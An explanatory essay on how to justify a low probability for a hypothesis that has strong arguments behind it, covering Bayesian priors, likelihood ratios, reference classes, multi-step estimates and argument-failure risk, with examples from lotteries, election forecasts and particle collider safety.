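# How to justify a low credence in a hypothesis that has strong arguments behind it

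## What is a low credence, and what does it mean to justify one?

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is unlikely, but would not be amazed by it, might have a credence in rain of 0.1. Philosophers study credences mostly in Bayesian epistemology, which asks how strongly people should believe things and how they should change their minds as evidence comes in. Much disagreement among informed people is about degree of belief. One person may find the arguments for a hypothesis strong and give it a fair chance of being true, while another who knows the same arguments gives it almost none.

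Does someone who doubts the hypothesis have to answer those arguments? If not, what else could justify such a low credence, and how low can it reasonably go? These questions arise for a forecast about AI called fast takeoff, in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within months or a few years. Definitions of fast takeoff vary, and well-informed people differ greatly in how likely they think it is.

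### Odds, priors and calibration

Betting gives credences a practical meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a toy principle on which a person with a credence of 0.2 in a claim should find it acceptable to pay $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Someone who hates betting might refuse at any price, so the principle doesn't describe how everyone behaves. Odds express the same information as the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4, which a bookmaker would call 4 to 1 against.

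A prior is the credence someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. For example, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe Casey, Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening program. About 1 newborn in 250,000 has the disorder, so the prior was 0.0004%. The test detects nearly every case, and the three statisticians estimated that it also gives a false alarm for about 1 healthy baby in 14,000. Among 250,000 newborns, one sick baby and about 18 healthy ones will test positive. Casey's posterior was therefore about 1 in 19, or 5.3%, which is still low even though the test result had raised it more than ten-thousandfold.

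The arithmetic doesn't determine the prior, and philosophers disagree about which priors are allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any internally consistent prior. Objective Bayesians also want it to be free of bias, by which they roughly mean that credence should be spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. So a doubter can do every calculation correctly and still be criticized for starting from an arbitrary prior.

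Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is an external check on credences. The psychologist Susan Joslyn explains in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) that a 20% chance of rain means rain will fall on 20% of the days with exactly those atmospheric conditions. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about one in five of the days they give a 20% chance. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so one wet day does not show that the forecaster was wrong to say 20%.

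### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

People use the word "unlikely" for 20%, for 2% and for 0.02%, and official vocabularies do not reliably separate them. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) compares several official scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for anything from 0 to 33%, which covers all three. On NATO's scale, 20% is "unlikely", while 2% and 0.02% are both "highly unlikely". Of the scales compared, only the European Food Safety Authority's has a different term for each: "unlikely", "extremely unlikely" and "almost impossible".

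When a credence is expressed in words, readers supply their own numbers. Pooling several studies, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) puts the average reading of "unlikely" at about 20% and of "very unlikely" at about 12%. So readers will, on average, take a writer who uses "very unlikely" for 2% to mean a probability six times higher. Even "rare" meant about 10% to people in the health studies that *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews. "Possible" is even less precise, since some people take it to mean almost no chance and others nearly an even chance, according to older research cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026).

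The three numbers make very different claims:

| Credence | Odds against | Fair price of a ticket paying $100 | Unbroken run of non-events that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 to 1 | $20 | about 15 |
| 2% | 49 to 1 | $2 | about 150 |
| 0.02% | 4,999 to 1 | 2 cents | about 15,000 |

The last column comes from the statistical rule of three. If an event never happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/*n*. If the probability were *p*, the chance of *n* trials without the event would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% once *n* × *p* reaches 3.

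The same rule applies to a forecaster's own record, with each past claim given 2% counted as a trial. It would take a run of at least 150 such claims, none of which came true, to provide decent evidence that the claims this person gives 2% come true no more than 2% of the time. A perfectly calibrated person expects about three surprises in 150 claims at 2%, and even one surprise raises the number of claims needed to roughly 240. At 0.02%, a forecaster who made one such claim every day would need 41 years without a surprise. It is hard to see how anyone who forecasts politics or technology by judgment could have a record like that.

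A very low credence therefore has to draw on something besides a count of past successes, and often it can. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction. Using the rule of three alone, the upper bound on the risk is 1.8%. But doctors already knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. If they had expected a similar risk from the new agent, and had been 95% sure that it was below 0.75%, their best estimate after the 167 patients would be 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%.

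Both calculations use the same number of patients. The estimate falls to near 0.02% because of the belief that the new agent resembles the old one, so a critic who doubts the resemblance has good reason to doubt the estimate. The doctors can't avoid this problem by claiming to assume nothing. Statisticians use several supposedly neutral priors, and the upper bound in this example ranges from almost zero to 1.8% depending on which one the doctors choose.

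### Mill's argument

None of this requires the doubter to have answered anyone's arguments. Many people object to dismissive low credences for this reason, and hold that anyone who rejects a hypothesis must first address the strongest arguments for it. This rule has no settled name, so we will call it the "engagement norm".

Its classic source is chapter 2 of John Stuart Mill's defence of free discussion, *On Liberty* (1859). Mill assumes for the sake of argument that the accepted opinion is true, and asks what is lost if nobody contests it. He argues that on any subject where people can differ, the truth depends on a balance between two sets of conflicting reasons, so a person who has only one set cannot weigh them against each other. As Mill puts it, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Such a person may have good reasons that no one has ever refuted. But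 someone who cannot refute the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring either opinion, and the rational course is to suspend judgment. Mill adds that one has to hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them, not just from one's own teachers, and has to invent such people where none exist.

Mill makes an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, but not for physics, where someone always has to show why the rival theory (phlogiston instead of oxygen, say) is wrong. He also considers the objection that ordinary people may not need to answer the other side themselves, so long as somebody can. He replies that, even if that is true, the specialists must know the difficulties in their most puzzling form, and they can't unless other people are free to state them. This is a good defence of free discussion, but it gives much weaker support to a duty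 on each individual to answer the other side, because a doubter who may trust specialists to have dealt with the arguments can hold a low credence without doing so personally.

The inference from "cannot refute the other side" to "no ground for preferring either opinion" also seems unjustified. A doubter may have grounds besides the two parties' arguments, such as how rarely similar events have happened in the past.

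### Credence, inquiry and public debate

People who appeal to the engagement norm can mean any of three rules, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

It can be a rule about rational credence: a low credence is unreasonable until its holder has met the strongest opposing arguments. Mill's remark about suspending judgment belongs here. So does a duty that the philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, distinguishes from the duty to engage, namely to lower one's confidence after hearing an argument out, finding each step compelling and failing to locate a flaw. (Fantl goes on to argue that in many ordinary situations neither duty holds.)

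It can also be a rule about how much to inquire before settling on a view. This rule is justified by its results, since people who look into opposing arguments should end up with more truth and less error. But then the downsides of inquiring count as well. Fantl lists time, interest, likely benefit and qualifications among the things that can outweigh a duty to engage. A person can break this rule and still have a rational credence. For example, a doctor might give a dangerous illness a 2% chance, which is right for the symptoms so far, but wrongly fail to order the cheap blood test that would settle the matter.

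Or the norm can concern what people owe each other in public debate. Fantl traces this version to Ralph Johnson and Trudy Govier, who study everyday argument. For Johnson, the purpose of arguing is to persuade people rationally, and an audience that knows of an objection should not be persuaded until the arguer has dealt with it. Govier extends the duty to objections the arguer thinks are silly, if the audience takes them seriously. Johnson applies the standard even to Martin Luther King, who wrote that answering every criticism would leave no time for constructive work. Other philosophers ground the duty in the rights of the people who disagree, especially when the dispute will decide laws that bind them. But Johnson makes responding to criticism a condition of remaining a participant in the argument, so on his account someone who privately gives a hypothesis a 2% credence and never argues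 about it owes nobody a reply.

Suppose an engineer receives a forty-page design for a perpetual motion machine and throws it away unread, giving it less than a 0.02% chance of working. The decision not to read it is surely fine, because reading it would take a day and almost certainly yield nothing. The engineer also owes the inventor no public answer, at least until a funding committee asks for an opinion and the engineer advises against a grant. Whether the credence is rational is a separate question, which depends on whether the law of conservation of energy can support so low a number when the engineer has not found the mistake in the design.

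### Withholding belief, and who carries the burden

If a doubter does break the rule about rational credence, Mill's remedy is to suspend judgment, which is very different from having a low credence. Most people have no view on whether the number of books in their local library is even, but they would be foolish to offer odds of 4,999 to 1 against it. A credence of 0.02% commits its holder to thinking such odds fair. It is therefore a mistake to give a hypothesis a tiny probability because you haven't looked into it, since not having looked is a reason to have no firm number.

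Philosophers disagree about how suspending judgment relates to credences. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) defends the view that belief is credence 1, disbelief is credence 0, and suspension is any precise credence in between. Jane Friedman had argued against this view on the grounds that rationality sometimes requires a credence of 0 and still permits suspension. Even if the view is right, suspending judgment is no reason to choose a low credence over a high one, since 0.02% and 99.98% both count as suspension.

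A low credence in a hypothesis is also a high credence in its negation, because the two must add up to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses $5 either way. The constraint is easy to overlook when people debate in words instead of numbers. In the human benchmark that Petridis and colleagues use, the average percentages that people attach to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, which leaves 15 percentage points that neither word covers.

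A person who gives fast takeoff 2% has a 98% credence that takeoff will be slower or will never happen. That confident claim needs as much support as a confident prediction of fast takeoff. Both sides are making a claim, so it doesn't help to say that the burden of proof lies on whoever makes one. Someone at 60% has to give reasons for preferring 60% to 2%, while the doubter has to justify 2% specifically over numbers like 20%, since a person at 20% would also expect fast takeoff not to happen. A critic who calls 2% too low should be ready to suggest a better number.

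People who doubt a hypothesis and people who believe it both have to justify their credences, but one side may need a stronger justification than the other, and neither has to start from 50%. In a fair lottery with 5,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.02% chance of winning. Someone can justify being 99.98% sure that a friend's ticket will lose by counting the tickets, without rebutting any of the friend's reasons for feeling lucky.

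## How can a hypothesis stay improbable when the arguments for it are strong?

Suppose the friend with one of the 5,000 lottery tickets phones to say it has won. Winners almost always phone. A friend with a losing ticket would make the same call perhaps once in 1,000 draws, as a joke or after misreading the number. The call is therefore about 1,000 times more probable if the ticket won than if it lost. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

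Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a credence on new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on miracles, gives it in odds form, which makes the arithmetic easy:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

Before the call, the odds that the ticket had won were 1 to 4,999. Multiplying them by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 4,999, or about 1 to 5, which is a credence of 17%. Although the call was very strong evidence, the friend has still probably lost.

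An argument's weight as evidence likewise depends on how much more likely someone would be to come across an argument this good if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

### Four ways to reach a low credence

Suppose someone has a credence of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, after hearing an argument with a likelihood ratio of 20. Their prior odds must have been 1 to 1,980, which is a probability of about 0.05%. That prior may be right, but it needs a separate justification, and a track record would have to contain about 6,000 non-events to support it on its own. With the same likelihood ratio, a prior of 1% would have risen to 17%, and a prior of 10% to 69%.

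A doubter who can't defend such a low prior might dispute the likelihood ratio instead. Evidence can fit a hypothesis perfectly and still be weak, if it would be almost as likely were the hypothesis false. A headache is what you would expect if you had a brain tumour, but healthy people often get headaches too. If the likelihood ratio is only 2, a prior of 0.5% is low enough to give a posterior of about 1%.

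The likelihood ratio may also depend on a doubtful premise. Suppose a working gas alarm always sounds when there is a leak and sounds 5% of the time when there isn't, a ratio of 20. If there is a 10% chance that the alarm is stuck on, it will sound 14.5% of the time without a leak, and the ratio falls to about 7. If the chance is 50%, the ratio is less than 2.

Finally, contrary evidence may keep the hypothesis improbable. Someone who started at 10% and fully accepts the original argument can still get below 1%, but only with contrary evidence that is more than 220 times as probable if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. Two independent counterarguments, each as strong as the original argument, would be enough.

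Showing that an argument is weak, or that one of its premises is doubtful, only moves the credence back towards the prior. If a doubter started at 10% and then found a fatal flaw in the argument, they should go back to 10%, not 1%. They can go lower if they expected a true hypothesis to have better arguments than this, because the lack of them is then evidence against it. So a very low credence always rests on a low prior or on contrary evidence.

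The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that once there is substantial evidence for a miracle, those who deny it should explain in some detail either why the initial presumption against it outweighs that evidence or what other evidence counts against it. A doubter can do this without refuting any of the evidence for the miracle.

### Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?

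People who defend a very low prior often quote the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized in 1979. In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) traces it to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles, especially David Hume's. Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. On one Bayesian reading, a miracle is more likely than not if its prior is higher than the chance of getting the same testimony without a miracle. This reading assumes that a real miracle would almost certainly produce the testimony. The lottery call fails the test because the ticket had a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning and a loser makes a false call once in 1,000 draws.

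On this reading, the saying follows from Bayes' theorem and nobody should object to it. But it doesn't specify which claims are extraordinary, and Sagan never defined the word. Marcello Truzzi, who had proposed a stronger version of the saying, defined it as "unexpected". Deming objects that this describes a person's reaction, which depends on their experience. Someone who has always lived in the tropics might find it extraordinary that water can freeze.

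In Deming's view, a claim is extraordinary only if a massive amount of existing evidence directly contradicts it, so being new or going against the consensus isn't enough. For example, in 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid impact had caused a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago. Their evidence included glass spherules and extra iridium in sediments of the right age. Critics called the idea an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence, which Deming considers a misuse of the phrase. His definition is too strict as a general account of low priors, because the claim that a particular lottery ticket will win has a low prior even though no evidence contradicts it. But Deming is right that calling a claim extraordinary doesn't show that its prior is low.

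The philosopher David Thorstad applies the saying to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *Epistemics*, Thorstad (2023) lists several of their claims that "most observers regard as extraordinary", including ambitious expectations about growth in AI, and asks for the extraordinary evidence. The request is reasonable, but Deming says that most observers' opinions can't make a claim extraordinary, so a doubter who takes this line still has to explain why the prior is low. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), writing about disputes over pseudoscience, similarly complain that people often use the burden of proof as a mere rhetorical gambit.

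Low priors are also easier to overcome than the saying suggests. After the lottery draw, a newspaper reports that ticket 3,127 won. That ticket had the same 1 in 5,000 chance as the friend's, and we can suppose that the newspaper misreports the winner once in 1,000 draws, the same error rate as a friend with a losing ticket. But a mistake could produce any of 4,999 wrong numbers, so if another ticket won, the chance that the newspaper would report 3,127 is about 1 in 5 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5 million, and readers can be 99.9% sure that 3,127 won.

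Xu argues in *Strong Evidence is Common* that everyday life is full of evidence like this. Perhaps one person in a million is named Mark Xu. Yet a stranger who hears Xu give that name would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that it is on Xu's driver's license. Saying the name takes about a second, and it moves the stranger's odds from 1 in a million to 20 to 1, which is a likelihood ratio of 20 million.

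The comments under Xu's essay point out some limits. Had Xu claimed to be Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, a listener should have been suspicious, because people who give a false name are much more likely to pick a famous one. One commenter calls such claims "fishy" as well as unlikely, a distinction from the philosopher William MacAskill. Another, Marcello Herreshoff, notes that if 1 person in 1,000 were an identity thief with a perfect forgery, checking driver's licenses could never make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a name. In a parody, *Weak Evidence is Common*, someone asked if they are evil answers "no", which has a likelihood ratio below 2 because evil people would say it too.

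Most arguments for contested forecasts seem to be weaker evidence than someone telling you their name. Clever people can usually produce a plausible case for a false forecast, whereas almost nobody says their name is "Mark Xu" unless it is. Still, a doubter can't assume that no argument could overcome a prior of 1 in 10,000, since ordinary evidence overcomes priors that low every day.

Weak pieces of evidence can also add up. As *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) recounts, Richard Price used Bayes's result against Hume as early as 1767, arguing that Hume had underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses. The mathematician Charles Babbage later generalized the point, arguing that if witnesses tell the truth more often than not, enough of them can outweigh any prior against a miracle. If each witness has a likelihood ratio of 10, six bring a one-in-a-million event to even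 odds, and nine bring it to 1,000 to 1.

This calculation needs the witnesses to be independent, but the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that even witnesses who haven't colluded are probably never independent in the required way. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them would tell the same false story, because they copied it from each other or the same trick fooled them. Then their combined ratio can never exceed 1,000, and the probability of the one-in-a-million event never rises above about 0.1%, however many witnesses there are. Similarly, ten researchers who all learned an argument from the same book count as much closer to one witness than to ten. Ahmed concedes that Babbage's argument can survive some dependence, as long as each extra witness keeps adding enough.

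### Choosing a comparison class

A prior often comes from a base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past) rather than from a feeling that the claim is extraordinary. The difficulty is deciding which events count as similar.

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Morris (2016), Silver's team compared Trump to weak earlier candidates like Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. After Trump won the nomination, Silver suggested in a post-mortem that the prior should have been 10 to 12% (discussed by Sam Wang in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, 2016).

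One of Wang's readers explains where this range came from. Silver compared Trump with six to eight earlier candidates, all of whom had lost. If you start by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then after *n* failures and no successes your estimate should be 1/(*n* + 2). That gives 12.5% for six candidates and 10% for eight. The same reader points out that Silver could have started from the field of about 16 candidates instead and got 6%. Another reader rejects the whole comparison class, arguing that Jesse Jackson, Gary Hart and Newt Gingrich were nothing like Trump.

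Wang doubts that the revised range means much, because choosing a prior takes judgment and Silver probably wouldn't have revised the range if Trump had lost. Wang preferred to rely on the polls, which showed Trump clearly ahead. Silver had discounted them in a December interview with WNYC Studios, saying that Trump's lead amounted to only 6 or 8% of the public, and that about 6% of people had once told Gallup that the moon landings were staged. He was treating the evidence as almost as likely if the hypothesis was false, which in this case led to a bad forecast.

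A reference class of eight cases is too small to support a prior of 2%, because eight losses in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of winning as high as 31%. The choice between classes matters a lot once evidence comes in. A likelihood ratio of 20 raises a prior of 2% to 29%, and a prior of 12% to 73%. A doubter should therefore try several classes before settling on a prior. The prior is well supported if all the reasonable classes give a low number. If only one does, the doubter has to defend the choice of that class.

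### Multiplying the steps

Silver arrived at his 2% by listing six "stages of doom" that Trump had to survive, from the early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention, and giving him at best a 50% chance at each. Six factors of 0.5 multiply to 0.0156, which rounds to 2%, as the statistician Peter Bruce explains in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*

This is a common way to arrive at a low credence, and small differences in the chance of each step have large effects:

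| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people shouldn't reason like this at all. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, written during the 2016 primaries, he notes that Trump had already survived four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that Trump would survive the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

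Yudkowsky's main objection is that the probability of each step has to assume that all the earlier steps have already happened. If Trump survives four stages that were each supposed to be a coin toss, the theory behind those odds is probably wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the usual theory of nominations doesn't apply to some candidate. If it doesn't, the candidate has a 90% chance of getting through each stage; if it does, the chance is 45%. At the start, the overall chance for any one stage is 49.5%, and multiplying six of those together gives 1.5%. The right answer is 6%, because most of the candidate's chance of winning comes from the case where the theory fails. If the candidate gets through four stages, the chance of getting through the other two is 59%.

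People know they are supposed to do this, but Yudkowsky thinks they rarely go far enough, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one.

The multiplication also leaves out other routes to the same result. For example, Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage. And people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 1. If a plan has 20 necessary steps and a 90% chance of success, the steps must average about 99.5% each. Someone who thinks no step deserves more than 95% will give the plan at most a 36% chance, and a motivated sceptic can always lower that figure by adding more steps.

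Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that each probability in the estimate did assume that nothing earlier had gone wrong. For instance, the chance that the cryonics organization goes out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. Kaufman had also considered other routes, such as reviving the frozen body directly, and put the probability of that one below 0.1%. Kaufman wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the estimate had been above a threshold chosen in advance.

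Kaufman agrees that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, but still thinks listing the steps is a good way to forecast because it makes people notice what could go wrong. Businesses use this method successfully to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy something. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

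The business example works because a shop can measure how many people who put something in their basket go on to pay for it, so its data already account for the earlier steps having happened. Most disputed forecasts have no such data. When the event is a one-off, such as a global catastrophe, someone has to guess each conditional probability, and the errors tend to go in the same direction.

Even so, Yudkowsky goes too far in rejecting the method. A chain of steps can't be more probable than its least probable step, no matter how the steps depend on each other. A hypothesis is improbable if it really needs six things to be true and each would still be doubtful after the others had come true. One check is to imagine learning that every step before the last two has happened, then estimate the probabilities of those two again. If the new estimates are much higher than the ones in the list, the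 product is too low.

Many arguments for surprising hypotheses need a long series of premises to all be true, and a doubter can fairly point out that this makes them fragile. But the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. Suppose an argument has six independent premises, each 70% likely to be true, so the chance that all six are true is about 12%. If the hypothesis would still have a 20% chance of being true when any premise is false, its total probability is about 29%, more than twice what the argument alone gives. Someone who doubts the argument for a fast AI takeoff, for instance, still has to consider the other ways one could happen.

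### When the arguments come mostly from one side

The likelihood ratio of an argument also depends on how it reached the person hearing it. In *Hume, Miracles, and Probabilities*, the Hume scholar Peter Millican describes a wealthy fraud called Psychic Sam, who regularly advertises predictions for local lotteries in many newspapers. Sam hopes people will overlook the failures and remember the occasional success. If each prediction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, 10,000 advertisements have a 63% chance of producing at least one hit. A reader who sees only that hit will take it as very strong evidence of psychic powers, but a fraud was more likely than not to get one.

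An argument is weaker evidence for a hypothesis if an advocate selected it from many considerations because it seemed to support the hypothesis. Suppose a consideration has a 30% chance of seeming to support the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. If you pick one at random and it seems to support the hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 3. But if an advocate goes through 20 independent considerations and tells you about one that seems to support it, the ratio is only about 1.1, because the advocate would find at least one 88% of the time even if the hypothesis were false.

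Audiences might hear the same six arguments for a hypothesis, but how much those arguments support it depends heavily on how many other considerations failed to. If six out of six considerations support the hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 729. If six out of 20 do, it is about 22. Six out of 40 is evidence against the hypothesis, by about 7 to 1, because a true hypothesis should have had about 12 supporting considerations.

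One of Thorstad's examples has this structure. The economist Robin Hanson notes that people worldwide have reported over 100,000 UFO sightings since 1940, and guesses that at least a thousand are dramatic and hard to explain. He concludes that secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, deserve substantial weight as the explanation for some of these. But a thousand is about 1% of the reports, and it wouldn't be very surprising if 1% of the people who report a UFO had made an unusually impressive mistake. Hanson thinks mistakes can explain only a modest fraction of the strong cases, but Thorstad complains that Hanson gives almost no argument for this. Hanson's conclusion depends on this claim, because the thousand reports are strong evidence only if honest mistakes would have produced far fewer.

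If people have mostly looked for arguments on one side, a doubter can reasonably give each of those arguments less weight. How much less depends on how hard they looked and what they left out, and the doubter needs some evidence about both. An organization's continued advocacy for the hypothesis isn't enough, since people also keep arguing for things they have investigated and found to be true. Doubters can be selective too, by choosing among comparison classes and lists of steps until the probability comes out low.

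When a dispute has had advocates on both sides for years, the easiest remedy is to read the other side's arguments. The discount applies only to arguments whose strength the reader has to judge by how convincing they seem. If a mathematician tries 1,000 proofs of a theorem and publishes the only one that works, the theorem is still true.

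## How low can a credence go if the reasoning behind it may be wrong?

A very low credence usually rests on an argument, such as a count of past cases or a calculation from physics. An argument can produce an arbitrarily small number, but people make mistakes in arguments far more often than once in a billion.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how the chance of faulty reasoning affects the final credence. Suppose scientists calculate that a possible catastrophe, X, has a probability of one in a billion. Let A be the claim that their argument is sound, i.e. that its theory, model and arithmetic are all good enough for the purpose. The scientists' figure is the probability of X given A. Their readers want the overall probability of X, which allows for the possibility that the argument is unsound.

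The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total probability of X is the probability that X happens and the argument is sound, plus the probability that X happens and the argument is unsound. To get each part, multiply the probability of the case by the probability of X in that case:

*P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)*

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They also suppose that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is flawed then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

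Errors that make a probability too low and errors that make it too high don't cancel out when the calculated probability is one in a billion, because almost any other number is higher. For the same reason, doubts about an argument should lower a credence of 99.9999%. The correction remains large even with a lot of doubt about the method itself. Ord and colleagues point out that if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take the one in a billion at face value, the total probability would still be about one in 10 million.

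### Inside and outside an argument

It helps to separate confidence inside an argument, which is how sure we are of the conclusion if the assumptions hold, from confidence outside it, which also accounts for the chance that the argument is wrong. The table compares the two for an event that would have a 10% probability if the argument failed.

| Probability inside the argument | Outside, with a 1% chance that the argument fails | Outside, with a 10% chance that it fails |
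|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.9% | 19% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.02% | 0.12% | 1.02% |
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 1% |

Someone with a credence of 20% can mostly ignore the chance that their reasoning is wrong. If their credence is 0.02%, a 10% chance that the argument is bad raises it fiftyfold, to about 1%. Starting from one in a billion instead barely changes that result.

If an argument against a hypothesis fails, the hypothesis is roughly as probable as you would have thought had nobody come up with the argument. So an argument you are 99% sure is sound can lower your credence by a factor of about 100 at most. Someone who would otherwise give a hypothesis 10%, and is 95% sure of an argument against it, can't go below 0.5%. To reach 0.02%, they would have to be at least 99.8% sure of the argument, and it is hard to justify that much confidence in any argument about politics or technology.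 Statistical models of US congressional elections, for example, have given a probability of 1 in 10,000 to results that occur almost every year.

Lotteries are an exception. A friend with one of 5,000 tickets has a 0.02% chance of winning. That number doesn't need correcting for the possibility that the draw is rigged, because there's no particular reason to think it would be rigged in the friend's favor. The correction matters when an argument has pushed a credence far from where it would otherwise be.

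### How often are arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues looked for error rates in science. About 1 in 16,000 articles in the biomedical database MEDLINE had been retracted, but one estimate from a statistical model is that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this estimate as a lower limit on serious flaws, since many flawed papers never get retracted. To gauge errors in simple arithmetic, they used hospital data, which show that staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

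Errors can also enter before the calculation, when the model leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's rate of heat loss to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the planet, so rechecking his calculations would not have revealed the error.

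These rates show that the chance of error in most arguments is far higher than one in a billion, but they are less useful for choosing the right number. Most of the 11% were rounding and transcription mistakes, and few of those would turn a safe experiment into a dangerous one. The formula uses the chance of a mistake big enough to overturn the conclusion, which must be lower than the chance of any mistake.

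Using several arguments can reduce the chance that the reasoning is wrong. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. This calculation doesn't hold if a single misunderstanding could undermine all three. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively.

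### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people worried that it could create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the planet into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year.

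That analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis was supposed to rule out. After the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth. They corrected the calculation for this and got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

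So the experts had missed a serious flaw, as Ord and colleagues emphasize. But fixing it lowered the upper limit by a factor of 2,000. A faulty argument that something is safe can still have a true conclusion, so the probability of disaster if the argument fails may still be very small.

The later dispute was about whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN started up in 2008, could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the case for safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC would have enough. A CERN group argued in 2003 that any such black holes would quickly evaporate,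 but a year later a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned whether they would. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a new and much more complex argument for safety. Given that history, it would have been rash to give the new argument only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong.

Their paper does give three arguments, each covering the case where the one before it fails. Several physical theories imply that small black holes evaporate. If they don't, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones. If stable, neutral black holes are possible, either they would take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

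Ord and colleagues thought this wasn't enough. Suppose society would accept an experiment with an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of disaster if it did fail would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to assume that it was.

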